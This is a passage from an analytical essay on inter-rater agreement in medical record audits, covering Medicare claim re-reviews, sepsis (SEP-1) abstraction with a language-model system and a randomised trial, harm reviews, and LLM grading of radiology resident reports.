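The contractors agreed on 727 claims, or 85.3%. Given how often each failed claims, they would have agreed on 71.7% by chance, so kappa is about 0.48. They agreed much less about errors. Of their 281 error findings, only 156 (56%) were on claims that the other contractor also failed. A reviewer who passed all 852 claims without reading them would have agreed with AdvanceMed more often (89.8%) than SafeGuard did.

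The gap was even wider in dollars. AdvanceMed found overpayments worth 1.9% of the money paid on these claims, and SafeGuard found 11%. Three disputed claims account for about half of that difference, so the dollar figures are a less reliable indication of the reviewers' habits than the counts.

Staff from both contractors and CMS then reviewed the 116 claims that only SafeGuard had failed. AdvanceMed agreed that 28 of them should have failed, mostly because the documents did not show that the patient needed the service.

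Another 42 were diagnostic tests with no doctor's order on file. AdvanceMed had accepted other evidence that the doctor wanted the test, such as a result the doctor had initialled. CMS decided this was not enough, but admitted it had accidentally left the requirement for an order out of the online manual AdvanceMed was using. CMS corrected the manual in January 2008 and told AdvanceMed not to recheck claims it had already reviewed, because there was no time.

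CMS attributed the remaining 46 to differences in professional judgement. In 19 of these, the contractors chose codes for a doctor's visit that were one level apart, and both said that equally qualified reviewers often differ by that much. The five coding teachers in King and colleagues' study also differed by no more than one level.

If AdvanceMed had failed the 28 conceded claims from the start, kappa would have been 0.62. If it had also failed the 42 tests without orders, kappa would have been 0.80. An omission from a manual therefore lowered agreement more than all the mistakes AdvanceMed admitted.

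The same counts give a rough estimate of the share of errors a professional reviewer catches, but it depends on whose reading of the rules is correct. AdvanceMed caught 78 of the 194 errors SafeGuard found, a sensitivity of 40%. If only the errors that CMS accepted count, it caught 78 of 148, or 53%. If the missing orders are excused as well, it caught 78 of 106, or 74%. These figures exclude the nine claims that only AdvanceMed failed. A model grader with a sensitivity of 60% could look better or worse than this human reviewer, depending on which errors count.

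### Wheelchairs, oxygen and clinical inference

The other two re-reviews concerned home medical equipment, such as wheelchairs, hospital beds and oxygen. Equipment claims are awkward to audit because the supplier sends the bill, but the best evidence that the patient needs the item is in the doctor's records. The supplier typically has only the doctor's order and a signed certificate of medical necessity. Under Medicare's manual, neither was enough by itself, and the patient's medical record had to support the claim.

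For fiscal 2006, however, CMS orally told AdvanceMed to decide mainly from the supplier's papers, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medical Review of Claims for the Fiscal Year 2006* (2008). AdvanceMed was to use "clinical inference", which meant concluding that the patient needed the item if the papers made this reasonably likely, and to ignore missing proof of delivery if nothing else was wrong with the claim.

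The Inspector General hired KePRO to review 363 of these claims again, first with the same procedures and records that AdvanceMed had used. Both contractors failed the same 23 claims, KePRO alone failed another 39, and AdvanceMed alone failed four. AdvanceMed conceded 18 of the 39 and admitted that it had not reviewed the documents adequately. It defended the other 21 as legitimate inferences. In one of them, a doctor had ordered diabetic testing supplies without stating how often the patient should test. AdvanceMed reasoned that the patient was dependent on insulin, that such patients have an accepted testing schedule, and that the quantity ordered was within the guidelines. KePRO failed the claim because the rule required the order to state the frequency.

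AdvanceMed considered whether the patient probably needed the supplies, while KePRO checked whether the supplier had the proof that Medicare requires.

In the third re-review, Palmetto GBA, which had audited equipment claims for Medicare until 2006, re-read 250 claims from fiscal 2008, again using AdvanceMed's documents. AdvanceMed had failed 23 of the claims. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Independent Contractor's Review of Durable Medical Equipment Claims* reports that Palmetto failed 175, including all 23 that AdvanceMed had failed.

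| Claims and second contractor | Both found an error | Only the second contractor did | Only AdvanceMed did | Neither did | Agreement | Agreement on errors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General claims 2008, SafeGuard | 78 | 116 | 9 | 649 | 85.3% | 56% | 0.48 |
| Equipment 2006, KePRO | 23 | 39 | 4 | 297 | 88.2% | 52% | 0.46 |
| Equipment 2008, Palmetto | 23 | 152 | 0 | 75 | 39.2% | 23% | 0.08 |

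Palmetto and AdvanceMed agreed on fewer than half of the claims they both audited. KePRO's sample included every very expensive claim and every claim for a powered wheelchair or scooter, which should have produced more errors, yet KePRO failed 17% of its claims and Palmetto failed 70%. The main reason seems to be that Palmetto refused to infer whether an item was necessary. Its officials said they could not decide this without medical records, and most of the claims had few or none. Officials at the four contractors that routinely audited equipment claims told the Inspector General that they also relied heavily on medical records. A supplier could therefore pass the audit used to calculate the national error rate but fail a routine audit with the same paperwork.

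After discussion, AdvanceMed conceded 17 of Palmetto's 152 additional errors, which raises kappa only to 0.15. The HHS Office of Inspector General also sorted Palmetto's 175 failures by the documents available, which helps separate oversights from strictness. Palmetto had failed 160 of the claims because the documents were insufficient. AdvanceMed had originally failed 21 of these (13%), and after a second look it agreed with Palmetto on 31 (19%). In the other 15 cases, the medical records were adequate and showed, in Palmetto's view, that the patient did not need the item. AdvanceMed had originally failed two of these (also 13%), but after a second look it agreed with Palmetto on nine (60%). Rereading therefore settled most of the disagreements over claims with adequate records, but few of the others, where the contractors disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. The difference is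 large, although only 15 claims had adequate records.

Across the three re-reviews, AdvanceMed passed 307 claims that a second contractor failed on the same documents, and it conceded 63 of them, about one in five. That share is only a rough measure of carelessness. The true share may be higher, because AdvanceMed had an interest in defending its own work. But CMS maintained that AdvanceMed had been following the agency's guidance on clinical judgement even in the 28 conceded cases from the general sample. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain most of the 307, since 156 were equipment claims on which AdvanceMed defended its inferences and 42 more were tests without orders.

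### What fuller records changed

KePRO then reviewed its 363 claims again with more evidence. The Inspector General's staff collected doctors' notes, test results and therapy evaluations, and for 170 high-risk claims they also interviewed or visited patients, suppliers and doctors.

CMS had published an error rate of 7.5% for equipment in 2006, weighted to represent all equipment claims. The comparable rate for AdvanceMed's own findings in its sample was 6.7%, as the HHS Office of Inspector General notes in an appendix. KePRO's first review of that sample, using the same documents, put the rate at 17.3% (90% confidence interval 13.5% to 21.1%), which is 10.6 percentage points higher. Its second review, which included additional evidence, put the rate at 28.9% (23.5% to 34.2%), another 11.6 points higher.

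CMS argued that further records would often have supported AdvanceMed's decisions on the 2008 equipment claims, and the Inspector General agreed that Palmetto would probably have found fewer errors with better records. But when KePRO did its second review with new records, it cleared only eight of the 62 claims it had failed and found errors in 39 claims it had passed. Of the 21 claims on which AdvanceMed had defended its inference, 18 remained errors.

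Five of the 39 new errors were claims without proof of delivery, which AdvanceMed had orders to overlook, so the second review applied a stricter rule as well as using more documents. The other 34 were claims where the doctors' records did not support what AdvanceMed had inferred. For example, the certificate for one oxygen claim gave a blood oxygen level low enough to qualify, but the medical records did not show that anyone had measured it. KePRO blamed the poor records on doctors who did not understand what Medicare required them to write down. Some of these patients may therefore have needed their equipment, so the 28.9% is not an estimate of how much of it was unnecessary.

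A few of the errors suggested fraud, and the visits turned up 11 possible cases. One doctor, named on a claim for a powered wheelchair, had never heard of the patient or the supplier. The patient had never heard of the doctor or the supplier either, and he and his wife, who had also been supplied with a wheelchair, could both walk. A reviewer, whether a nurse or a language model, has little chance of catching such a case from a supplier's tidy paperwork alone.

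CMS estimated that adopting the Inspector General's recommendations, including the fuller records and the interviews, would cost the programme an extra $1.25 million to $2.5 million. Language models could make reading the extra records cheaper, but someone would still have to collect them from the doctors and visit the patients.

### Stricter rules since 2009

In its reply to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CMS accepted much of the blame. One section of its manual allowed reviewers to rely on clinical judgement, while another required more extensive records. CMS called both interpretations reasonable, even though they could lead to opposite decisions on the same claim. In March 2009 it told AdvanceMed that clinical judgement could not override documentation requirements, and it began revising the manual. It had also changed the process for equipment claims so that AdvanceMed asked the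 supplier for the doctor's records and, if they did not arrive, asked the doctor directly.

The agreement figures above therefore describe an older version of the programme, and reviewers working under the clearer rule may well agree more often. However, the type of finding that caused most of the problems is still common. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes most improper payments across its programmes to documentation that was insufficient for a reviewer to tell whether the payment was proper.

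According to the fact sheet, the improper payment rate for traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, was 6.55% in fiscal 2025, or $28.83 billion, down from 7.66% the year before. These figures imply total payments of about $440 billion, so a change in reviewers' strictness that moved the rate by one percentage point would change estimated improper payments by about $4.4 billion. The rate was 4.4% in fiscal 2006, but reviewers now have to fail claims that AdvanceMed was told to pass, so the increase since then doesn't show that billing has got worse.

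### A model learns one contractor's reading

A model grader's measured accuracy depends on whose audit findings are used to train and test it. Suppose a developer had trained a model to reproduce AdvanceMed's 2008 equipment reviews perfectly. The model would have scored 100% when tested against AdvanceMed's findings, but the same model would have agreed with Palmetto on 39% of the same 250 claims and caught 13% of the errors Palmetto found.

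A model that reproduced SafeGuard's findings perfectly would have appeared to raise 116 false alarms when tested against AdvanceMed's findings on the 852 general claims. CMS eventually accepted 70 of those as real errors. Training the model further on AdvanceMed's findings would have removed the alarms but made the model worse by CMS's standard.

Giving the model the written rules instead of past findings avoids some of this, but the model has to interpret the rules itself. Before 2009, those rules included both sections of the manual and no instruction about which one to prefer. CMS's instructions for 2006 were oral, so the written rules would not have included them. In practice, the developer often settles the matter in the prompt. Hölter and colleagues told their billing grader that the absence of a contradiction does not count as support, which is close to Palmetto's view. A prompt that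 allowed reasonable inferences from the rest of the file would have put the same model closer to AdvanceMed.

Old findings also go out of date. An equipment claim that AdvanceMed approved by inference in 2008 could be a correct training example under the guidance of the time but an incorrect one after March 2009, even though no document in the file had changed. A developer who pools findings from several years or several contractors would teach the model contradictory rules unless each finding came with the rule and the documents behind it.

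## The sepsis treatment measure: human abstractors, a language model and a trial

In the equipment audits, contractors could defend opposite findings because Medicare's manual supported both. That should be less likely with SEP-1, the sepsis measure, because CMS lays it out as a single flowchart with defined answers at each step. Abstractors still often reach different results, commonly because they disagree about when the patient's sepsis began.

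### How the clock works

CMS introduced SEP-1 in October 2015, and hospitals abstract about 20 cases a month for it. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* lists the required treatment. Within three hours, staff must take blood cultures, give antibiotics and measure lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when the circulation fails. Patients with low blood pressure or a very high lactate also need 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram. If the first lactate result was raised, staff must repeat the test within six hours. Patients with septic shock, the most severe form, need further steps. A case fails the measure if staff miss any required step.

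The deadlines run from "time zero". Rhee, Brown and colleagues (2018) give its definition in *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates*. The chart must show a suspected or confirmed infection, at least two signs of inflammation (such as a temperature above 38.3°C or a heart rate above 90), and at least one sign of organ failure (such as a systolic blood pressure below 90), all within six hours of each other. Time zero is when the last of these three appears, or when a clinician explicitly writes that the patient has severe sepsis or septic shock.

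Suppose a patient has a fever and a fast pulse at 14:00 and a raised lactate at 14:20. A note at 14:30 mentions possible pneumonia, and a nurse gives the antibiotic at 17:45. Time zero is 14:30, so the antibiotic came 15 minutes after the three-hour limit and the case fails. An abstractor who overlooks that note and finds the next mention of pneumonia, at 15:10, will pass the case.

Abstractors also have to decide whether a sign of organ failure is new, because chronic problems don't count. They must drop some patients from the measure, such as those who receive only comfort care. These patients are "out of measure" and don't affect the hospital's compliance rate.

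### How often human abstractors agree

Rhee and colleagues studied 80 cases from 2016 at three large teaching hospitals. At each hospital, the official abstractor and two clinicians independently reviewed the same charts. All three put time zero within a minute of each other in only 29 cases (36%). They agreed to within an hour in 59% of cases and to within three hours in 68%.

The reviewers agreed in 25 of 55 cases when sepsis began in the emergency department or on the day of admission, but in four of 25 when it began later in the stay. An abstractor may have to search dozens of progress notes, many of them copied and pasted from earlier ones, to find the first mention of an infection.

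The official abstractors passed 24% of the cases. The stricter clinician at each hospital passed 11%, and the more lenient one passed 19%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.39 for pass or fail among all three reviewers. Kappa between the two clinicians alone was 0.28.

These kappas are low partly because few cases passed. The published counts imply that two of the three reviewers, picked at random, agreed on pass or fail in about 82% of cases, compared with 71% expected by chance. They agreed on pass or fail much more often than on time zero, presumably because many cases failed whichever time zero was used. Reviewers who agreed that a case passed or failed may still have read the chart differently, just as the coding teachers chose the same code for different reasons.

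The clinicians had only an hour's training, so Rhee and colleagues may understate how well professional abstractors agree, though a larger study suggests not by much. Bauer, Gonet and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater Agreement for Abstraction of the Early Management Bundle*, compared local abstractors' work in a group of hospitals with a lead abstractor's review of the same 580 cases. The two matched on every relevant item in 67% of cases, with a kappa of 0.40. The most common discrepancy, in 60 cases, was over when severe sepsis began.

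The lead abstractor's review raised monthly compliance by 1% on average, but the change at individual hospitals ranged from a 49% decrease to a 40% increase. Abstractors' errors may therefore largely cancel out across a hospital group but still make one hospital's monthly figure nearly meaningless. The typical hospital had about 16 cases a month, so a few changed findings could shift its rate substantially.

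Better abstractors would not remove all the disagreement. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, a survey of intensive care doctors, found that even those who were confident in applying the definitions often disagreed about whether a patient had sepsis. They differed on whether there was an infection, whether an organ was failing and whether the infection had caused the failure. A study of SEP-1 can establish what the chart supports under CMS's rules, but there may be no firm diagnosis to check that against.

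### Fixed code for the numbers, a model for the notes

The 2024 system from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) divides the work between ordinary code and a language model, much as Hölter and colleagues' billing grader does. Boussina and colleagues translated the 63-step flowchart into code that reads blood pressures, laboratory results and drug times from the electronic record and checks, for example, whether a nurse took the blood culture before the deadline. When a step depends on free text, the code sends a question to the language model, with CMS's guidance in the prompt. The study lists 31 questions, of which 15 go to the model, including whether severe sepsis was present, when the last criterion was met and whether the patient refused treatment.

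The model was SOLAR 10.7B, an open model that is now long out of date and was small enough to run on one graphics card in the university's private cloud. Software split the notes into 1,000-character passages and gave the model only the six closest in meaning to each question, roughly 1,000 words, rather than the whole chart. If the first mention of an infection was in the seventh-closest passage, the model could not find it.

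Boussina and colleagues tested the system on 100 cases that UCSD had reported to CMS between January and May 2022. Specialists from an outside company had abstracted the cases, and under the university's normal process, nurses and then a physician checked the abstractions. The system put 90 cases in the same category (pass, fail or out of measure) as the reported abstraction, for a kappa of 0.82. The physician who chairs the university's sepsis committee reviewed the other ten and judged the system more accurate in four and the abstractors more accurate in six.

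In two of the four cases where the system was right and the abstractors were wrong, the abstractors had overlooked notes about an infection. The other two cases involved an abnormal clotting test and a rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in a patient with chronic kidney disease. Apparently none of the human checks had caught these mistakes before the hospital reported the cases.

Three of the system's six errors were caused by missing data, such as blood pressures measured through a line in an artery, and not by the model. The team fixed these by adding the missing fields. In the other three, the model misread text about the time of infection, palliative care and an acceptable delay in taking blood cultures. In one case, which may be one of these three, the model took palliative radiotherapy to mean that the patient was receiving comfort care only.

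The split made the system easier to repair, because a programmer can add a missing blood pressure field once and correct the same error in every similar case. It also means the 90% is a score for the whole system. Only about half of the disagreements involved free text, and on those the physician agreed with the model twice and with the abstractors three times.

One wrong answer can also send the code down the wrong branch of the flowchart. The system's answers to any one of the 31 questions changed the final category in at most three of the 100 cases, but across all the questions the errors added up to ten wrong or disputed categories. Five of the ten came from the two questions that establish whether severe sepsis was present and when it began.

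### What 90% agreement leaves out

Much of the agreement was on cases excluded from the measure. The abstractors classified 62 of the 100 cases as "out of measure", and the system classified 61 that way. A program that always answered "out of measure" would have agreed with the abstractors 62% of the time.

The published totals are enough to estimate agreement on the rest. The system, the abstractors or both put between 39 and 43 cases in the measure, depending on how the ten disagreements were distributed. The system and the abstractors gave the same finding on 74% to 77% of these cases.

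Boussina and colleagues cite the kappa of 0.39 that Rhee and colleagues found for human reviewers as evidence of how unreliable manual review is. The system's kappa of 0.82 is about twice as high, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Rhee and colleagues removed the out-of-measure cases before their reviewers started. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on about 82% of the remaining cases. That figure is not strictly comparable with the San Diego percentage either, because some of the San Diego disagreements may have been about whether a case belonged in the measure. Still, the two percentages give no reason to think that the system agreed with people more often than people agree with one another.

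The expert review introduces a different bias because it covered only the disagreements. If all 90 agreed findings were right, the system was right on 94 cases and the abstractors on 96, so even on the study's own evidence the abstractors did slightly better. Both scores are probably too high, because the review could change an apparent error to a correct answer but could not find errors in the agreed findings.

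Suppose a model and a human reviewer are each right on 90 of 100 charts, and an expert settles their disagreements. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 20 charts, the expert sides with each on ten, and both correctly score 90%. If six of their ten mistakes are the same, they disagree on only eight charts, the expert sides with each on four, and both score 96% because their shared mistakes count as correct. The score exceeds their true accuracy by exactly the proportion of charts on which both are wrong, so it rises as they share more mistakes.

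Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration singles it out among common inappropriate practices in its advice to test makers, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA diagnostics guidance*.

To guard against shared errors, Boussina and colleagues had the same physician check a random tenth of the 90 agreed cases, and the physician found no errors. A sample of nine cases makes it unlikely that shared errors were very common, but it is too small to show that they were rare. If 24 of the 90 agreed findings had been wrong, a random nine would still have contained no errors about one time in 20.

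The system also gave identical categories in three separate runs, partly because the team had used a setting that makes the model's answers less random. Later data from the deployed system were less consistent. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) recorded 3,766 answers from the San Diego model over three months. When the system asked the same question about the same patient more than once, pairs of answers matched 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% for whether there was an infection and 88.4% for whether there was severe sepsis. Those two questions also decide time zero, and human abstractors have the most trouble with them. Taking the majority of several answers will hide some of this variation from anyone who sees only the final category.

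### The trial in two emergency departments

UCSD has since replaced its outside abstractors with a process in which people check the system's work. In the 2026 trial, Boussina and colleagues tested whether faster audits would also change what doctors do. They randomised all 66 senior doctors who regularly worked in the university's two emergency departments, and the results cover 301 patients treated between December 2024 and July 2025. The system now used Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model.

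In the feedback group, the system audited each patient's chart at discharge. The doctor then received an e-mail with congratulations or an explanation of what had gone wrong and how to improve the care or the documentation. Sometimes the director of the hospital's sepsis programme also phoned. Doctors in the control group got feedback only if their patient was in the monthly sample for CMS, usually three or four months after discharge.

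Compliance was 82.9% in the feedback group and 70.1% in the control group. The estimated improvement was 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). The model and the expert reviewers agreed on 92% of cases.

The 92% does not measure how well the model would perform unsupervised. The three reviewers who made the final decisions were checking the system's findings, so they seem to have known the model's answer before giving theirs. The team also kept improving the system as the reviewers found mistakes. Even so, the reviewers overruled about one finding in 12. The trial tested rapid feedback on every case, checked by people. A large enough team of human abstractors could have provided the same feedback, although few hospitals would pay for one.

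The counts below are from the trial, apart from the row for other steps, which is calculated from them.

| | Rapid feedback | Usual feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the measure | 30 of 175 (17.1%) | 35 of 117 (29.9%) |
| Failed on the fluid step | 3 | 16 |
| Failed on any other step | 27 of 175 (15.4%) | 19 of 117 (16.2%) |
| Received less than 30 ml/kg, where measured | 19 of 73 (26.0%) | 19 of 57 (33.3%) |
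| Admitted to intensive care | 36 of 180 (20.0%) | 25 of 121 (20.7%) |
| Died within 30 days | 25 of 180 (13.9%) | 13 of 121 (10.7%) |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the fluid step. The two groups failed the other steps, including antibiotics and blood cultures, at almost the same rate.

In each group, 19 patients received less than the full amount of fluid, which SEP-1 allows if the doctor documents a good reason. If all the failures on the fluid step came from these patients, 16 of the 19 failed in the control group and three of the 19 failed in the feedback group. That assumption is probably not exactly right, since a patient can also fail because the fluid came too late. Most likely, though, doctors in the feedback group learned to document their reasons. A larger share of patients in the feedback group also received the full amount, 74.0% against 66.7%, but a difference of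 this size could easily be due to chance.

Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that better documentation may explain the result. Better documentation is still useful, because a written reason tells the next doctor that the lower dose was deliberate. It is also worth money to the hospital now that CMS has added SEP-1 to a programme that ties payments to quality. More fluid would not necessarily have been better care. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that recent trials have not settled whether generous or restrictive early fluids are better.

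The trial found no significant difference in deaths or intensive care admissions. There were so few deaths that it could have detected only a very large effect, and the confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 35% lower with feedback to almost three times as high. Any effect may also have been small. *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, reports on a study in which patients whose care met SEP-1 seemed to survive more often. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how complicated their cases looked.

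The groups were also uneven, with 180 patients in one and 121 in the other. Boussina and colleagues attribute this to differences in shifts and to doctors who left. Four doctors stopped working in the departments and nine had no eligible patients, which left 30 doctors in the feedback group and 23 in the control group. This explains most of the gap in patient numbers, but it is a little odd that seven of the nine doctors without eligible patients were in the control group. A physician who rated the trial for a McMaster University research service warned that doctors knew their group and that this could have influenced which patients they took on.

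Documentation could have had a similar effect. A patient enters the measure only if the notes support severe sepsis, so doctors who changed how they wrote about sepsis may also have changed which patients were counted. The control group also had somewhat more patients with heart failure (20% against 16%) and kidney disease (21% against 15%), and doctors are more likely to hold back fluid from these patients. These differences are too small to explain a drop from 13.2% to 1.7% in failures on the fluid step, but they could have contributed.

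One of the three reviewers who decided whether a case complied was also the sepsis director who phoned doctors in the feedback group, so he knew which group at least some of those doctors were in. This is a weakness because the measure leaves so much room for judgement, though it would matter less if the other reviewers did not know the groups. The trial had begun as a quality improvement project, so the team registered it only afterwards, at the journal's request.

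Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the technology. According to UC San Diego Health's *Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (2026), part of the trial's funding came through Clairyon, a digital health start-up that three of them co-founded and hold equity in. The university's announcement of the earlier study, *AI Could Transform How Hospitals Produce Quality Reports* (2024), discloses a similar arrangement between that study's lead author and another start-up, Healcisio.

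### Evidence from other hospitals

An independent replication would settle many of these doubts, but no other hospital appears to have published one. The closest is a Michigan study of one part of the task, calculating time zero. *Development and validation of an algorithm to identify severe sepsis onset* (Homayouni, Morrell and colleagues, 2026) used laboratory values, vital signs and clinical notes for the calculation, and compared the results with 2,030 manually abstracted cases.

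The preprint of the Michigan study gives more detail on the hardest part, identifying the first sign that someone suspected an infection. In a subset of 516 cases, the algorithm matched the abstractors 28% of the time when it relied on antibiotic orders and 42% when it used the notes. Combining these with orders for cultures raised the figure to 44%. This agreement is poor, but two clinicians in the study by Rhee and colleagues put time zero within a minute of each other in only 43% of cases.

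The algorithm's time zero was also about half an hour earlier than the abstractors' on average. Some of the earlier times may be correct, since the San Diego abstractors had overlooked notes about infection in two of the ten disputed cases. But an earlier time zero means earlier deadlines, so a hospital's compliance rate could fall if it switched from its abstractors to such an algorithm, even if its patients got the same treatment.

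## Reviews of record quality and patient harm: checklist items and judgement items

Abstractors for the sepsis measure can look up when a nurse took a blood culture, but they have to judge whether a patient's organ failure is new. Reviews of record quality and patient harm also mix items that reviewers can look up with items they have to judge. Reviewers usually agree more on the first kind, but an item's label doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

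### Auditors who repeated their own audits

*Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit* reports a test at a Canadian chiropractic college in which three auditors checked the same 24 patient files against a list of 61 items. Each auditor checked eight files a week for three weeks, then rechecked the first week's eight in the fourth week. The college classed 20 items as objective, and auditors answered these yes, no or not applicable. The other 41 were subjective, and auditors could answer complete, partially complete, absent or not applicable.

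| | Objective items | Subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| Different auditors | 82% agreement, kappa 0.59 | 70% agreement, kappa 0.44 |
| Same auditor, repeated | 89% agreement, kappa 0.75 | 82% agreement, kappa 0.63 |

On a second reading, the auditors changed nearly one in five of their own subjective findings. The most consistent auditor had a kappa of 0.76 on these items, and the least consistent had 0.49.

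A more consistent grader can agree with a reviewer more often than the reviewer agrees with themselves, just as a model can agree with two reviewers more than they agree with each other. If an auditor gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no item 90% of the time, two of their audits will match 82% of the time, but a model that always gave that answer would match each audit 90% of the time.

The division between objective and subjective items looks much less clear in the results for single items. Nine of the 20 objective items reached a kappa of 0.6 between auditors, compared with seven of the 41 subjective ones. But seven of those nine objective items came from one section of the list, where most items were about whether people had signed the consent forms. Outside that section, two of 13 objective items and six of 39 subjective items reached 0.6, or 15% of each.

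The college seems to have sorted items into objective and subjective by the form of the answer. An item on whether the patient's goals were "appropriate", specific and measurable counted as objective because the answer was yes or no, but its kappa was 0.05. The item on palpation (examining the patient by touch) counted as subjective, but the auditors agreed on it in every file.

Another objective item asked whether a form for exchanging medical information was present and complete. Different auditors agreed on only 35% of files, with a kappa just below zero, but the same auditors matched their own earlier answers on 88% of files, with a kappa of 0.81. Most likely each auditor had a settled but different idea of what the item meant, perhaps of when the form was not applicable, since random mistakes would also have made auditors disagree with their own earlier answers. Similarly, comparing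 repeated runs of one model would not reveal that it interprets an item differently from other reviewers.

### Reviews that look for harm

Hospitals also review records to find adverse events, which are injuries caused by health care rather than by the patient's illness. In the Global Trigger Tool, a nurse spends up to 20 minutes searching a record for about 50 warning signs, such as a drug given to reverse an overdose. A doctor then assesses the possible harm. In the Harvard method, a nurse screens the record against about 18 criteria. A doctor then answers detailed questions about whether there was an injury, whether it prolonged the stay or caused disability or death, and whether health care was responsible.

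Kappa between reviewers, pooled across studies published up to early 2015, was 0.65 for the Global Trigger Tool and 0.55 for the Harvard method. It was 0.48 when reviewers using the Harvard method judged whether the harm was preventable. Teams of at most five reviewers agreed more than larger teams, even though they had received the least training. A small team probably settles doubtful cases by discussing them and remembers the decisions, which makes its findings more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. None of these studies checked the reviewers' findings against autopsies or direct observation of care.

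More recent figures are similar. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a second reviewer agreed with the original finding on 30 of 35 records (86%), for a kappa of 0.59. The reviewers agreed on all 35 after discussion, but the 86% is a better guide to how often a different reviewer would reach the same finding.

Agreement was much worse among general practitioners who looked for avoidable harm in the records of English prisoners. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* reports 92.9% agreement on 3,447 cases but a kappa of 0.12. These figures imply that both doctors found avoidable harm in fewer than one in ten of the cases where at least one did. The study team also reviewed 335 cases and agreed with the doctors on 69%. The doctors often saw harm where the team saw substandard care that had not hurt anyone, so the two groups could read the same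 facts in the notes and still differ about what the care had caused.

### What training achieves

In *Achieving high inter-rater reliability in establishing data labels* (2024), six nurses went through four rounds of training before they reviewed 70 charts for 20 existing illnesses and 18 kinds of adverse event. Their kappa stayed between 0.70 and 0.87 throughout the test and was 0.80 overall. The overall figure is well above the pooled figures for harm reviews, but it includes items such as existing illnesses, which are probably easier to agree on than harm. The study had no untrained group, so the effect of the training is unknown.

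Three nurses who reviewed Australian nursing home records had a week's training, a manual and weekly meetings. According to *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*, their kappa on mock records was 0.71 for whether an indicator of good care applied to a resident and 0.67 for whether staff had met it.

A Pennsylvania health plan offers better evidence of improvement because it measured agreement every year from 1997 to 2000. *Methodology to Improve Data Quality from Chart Review* (Cassidy, Marsh and colleagues, 2002) compared the plan's reviewers with one highly experienced nurse on HEDIS, a standard set of quality measures for American health plans. Each year, the plan retrained its reviewers and revised its methods for the measures with low agreement. Kappa for cervical smear tests rose from 0.50 in 1997 to 1.00 in 1998. For check-ups of children aged three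 to six, it rose from 0.37 in 1998 to 1.00 in 1999.

Some improvement would have happened anyway, since the worst measure in one year's sample is worst partly by chance. By 2000 the plan reported perfect kappas for 17 of 21 measures, but four of those 17 are questionable. The expected agreement on those four was also 100%, which means both reviewers had given every chart the same answer. Kappa is then zero divided by zero, and the data cannot show whether the reviewers would have agreed on a chart that deserved the other answer.

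Still, a rise from 0.37 to 1.00 is unlikely to be due to luck alone. The plan's changes also removed some judgement from the task. Reviewers now recorded the date of a vaccine instead of whether the child had received it. In 2000 the plan introduced laptops with software that counted a patient as compliant only if all the required data were present. Cassidy and colleagues cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of these changes, but I would guess that the changes mattered more. When results from the harm studies were pooled, reviewers with more hours of training did not agree significantly more often.

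### Models that compare draft and final radiology reports

To show whether models widen the gap between checklist and judgement items, a study needs results for each kind from both the model and at least two people. Two studies of radiology training provide them. Residents draft reports, senior radiologists correct them, and the grader classifies the corrections.

In *Evaluation of radiology residents’ reporting skills using large language models*, Atsukawa, Tatekawa and colleagues (2025) gave two radiologists and three models 100 pairs of draft and final reports from Japan. The researchers ran each model three times and used its most frequent answer. The table gives kappas for two of the models, with the figure for the first radiologist before the slash and the second after it.

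| Type of correction | Between the radiologists | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a missing finding | 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.15 / 0.14 |
| Deleted a finding | 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.67 | −0.04 / −0.04 |
| Noted that something was absent | 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.43 | −0.15 / −0.13 |
| Corrected the wording | 0.92 | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| Corrected the interpretation | 0.84 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.39 |
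| Proposed further tests or treatment | 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.26 / 0.26 |

The gap in agreement between missing findings and interpretation appears to be much larger for GPT-4o than for the radiologists. Kappa between the two radiologists was 0.06 lower for interpretation, while GPT-4o's kappa was 0.43 lower with one radiologist and 0.27 lower with the other.

Much of this drop comes from how kappa treats rare outcomes. Corrected interpretations were less common than missing findings, which raised chance agreement from about 50% to about 72%. GPT-4o agreed with the first radiologist on 86% of reports for missing findings and 80% for interpretation, and with the second on 85% and 84%. The radiologists' kappas suggest that they disagreed with each other on about five reports per 100 for each item. GPT-4o therefore disagreed with them on about ten more reports per 100 for missing findings,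 and between ten and 15 more for interpretation. It clearly matched the radiologists less well than they matched each other, but its agreement was only slightly lower on the judgement item than on the factual one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite pattern. It was poor at noticing added and deleted findings, yet better than GPT-4o at recognising corrected wording. The difficulty of an item for people is therefore not a reliable guide to its difficulty for a model. (Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.)

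The radiologists' agreement was also unusually high. They were the study's first two authors, so they presumably shared an understanding of the criteria. Their software highlighted every changed line in colour, whereas the models had only the text of the two reports.

In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025), four senior radiologists, four residents and GPT-4o reviewed 100 pairs of breast imaging reports. Agreement among the eight human readers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 on whether the draft had omitted or added important findings, 0.60 on whether the resident had used technical terms properly, and 0.57 on whether the diagnosis fitted the description.

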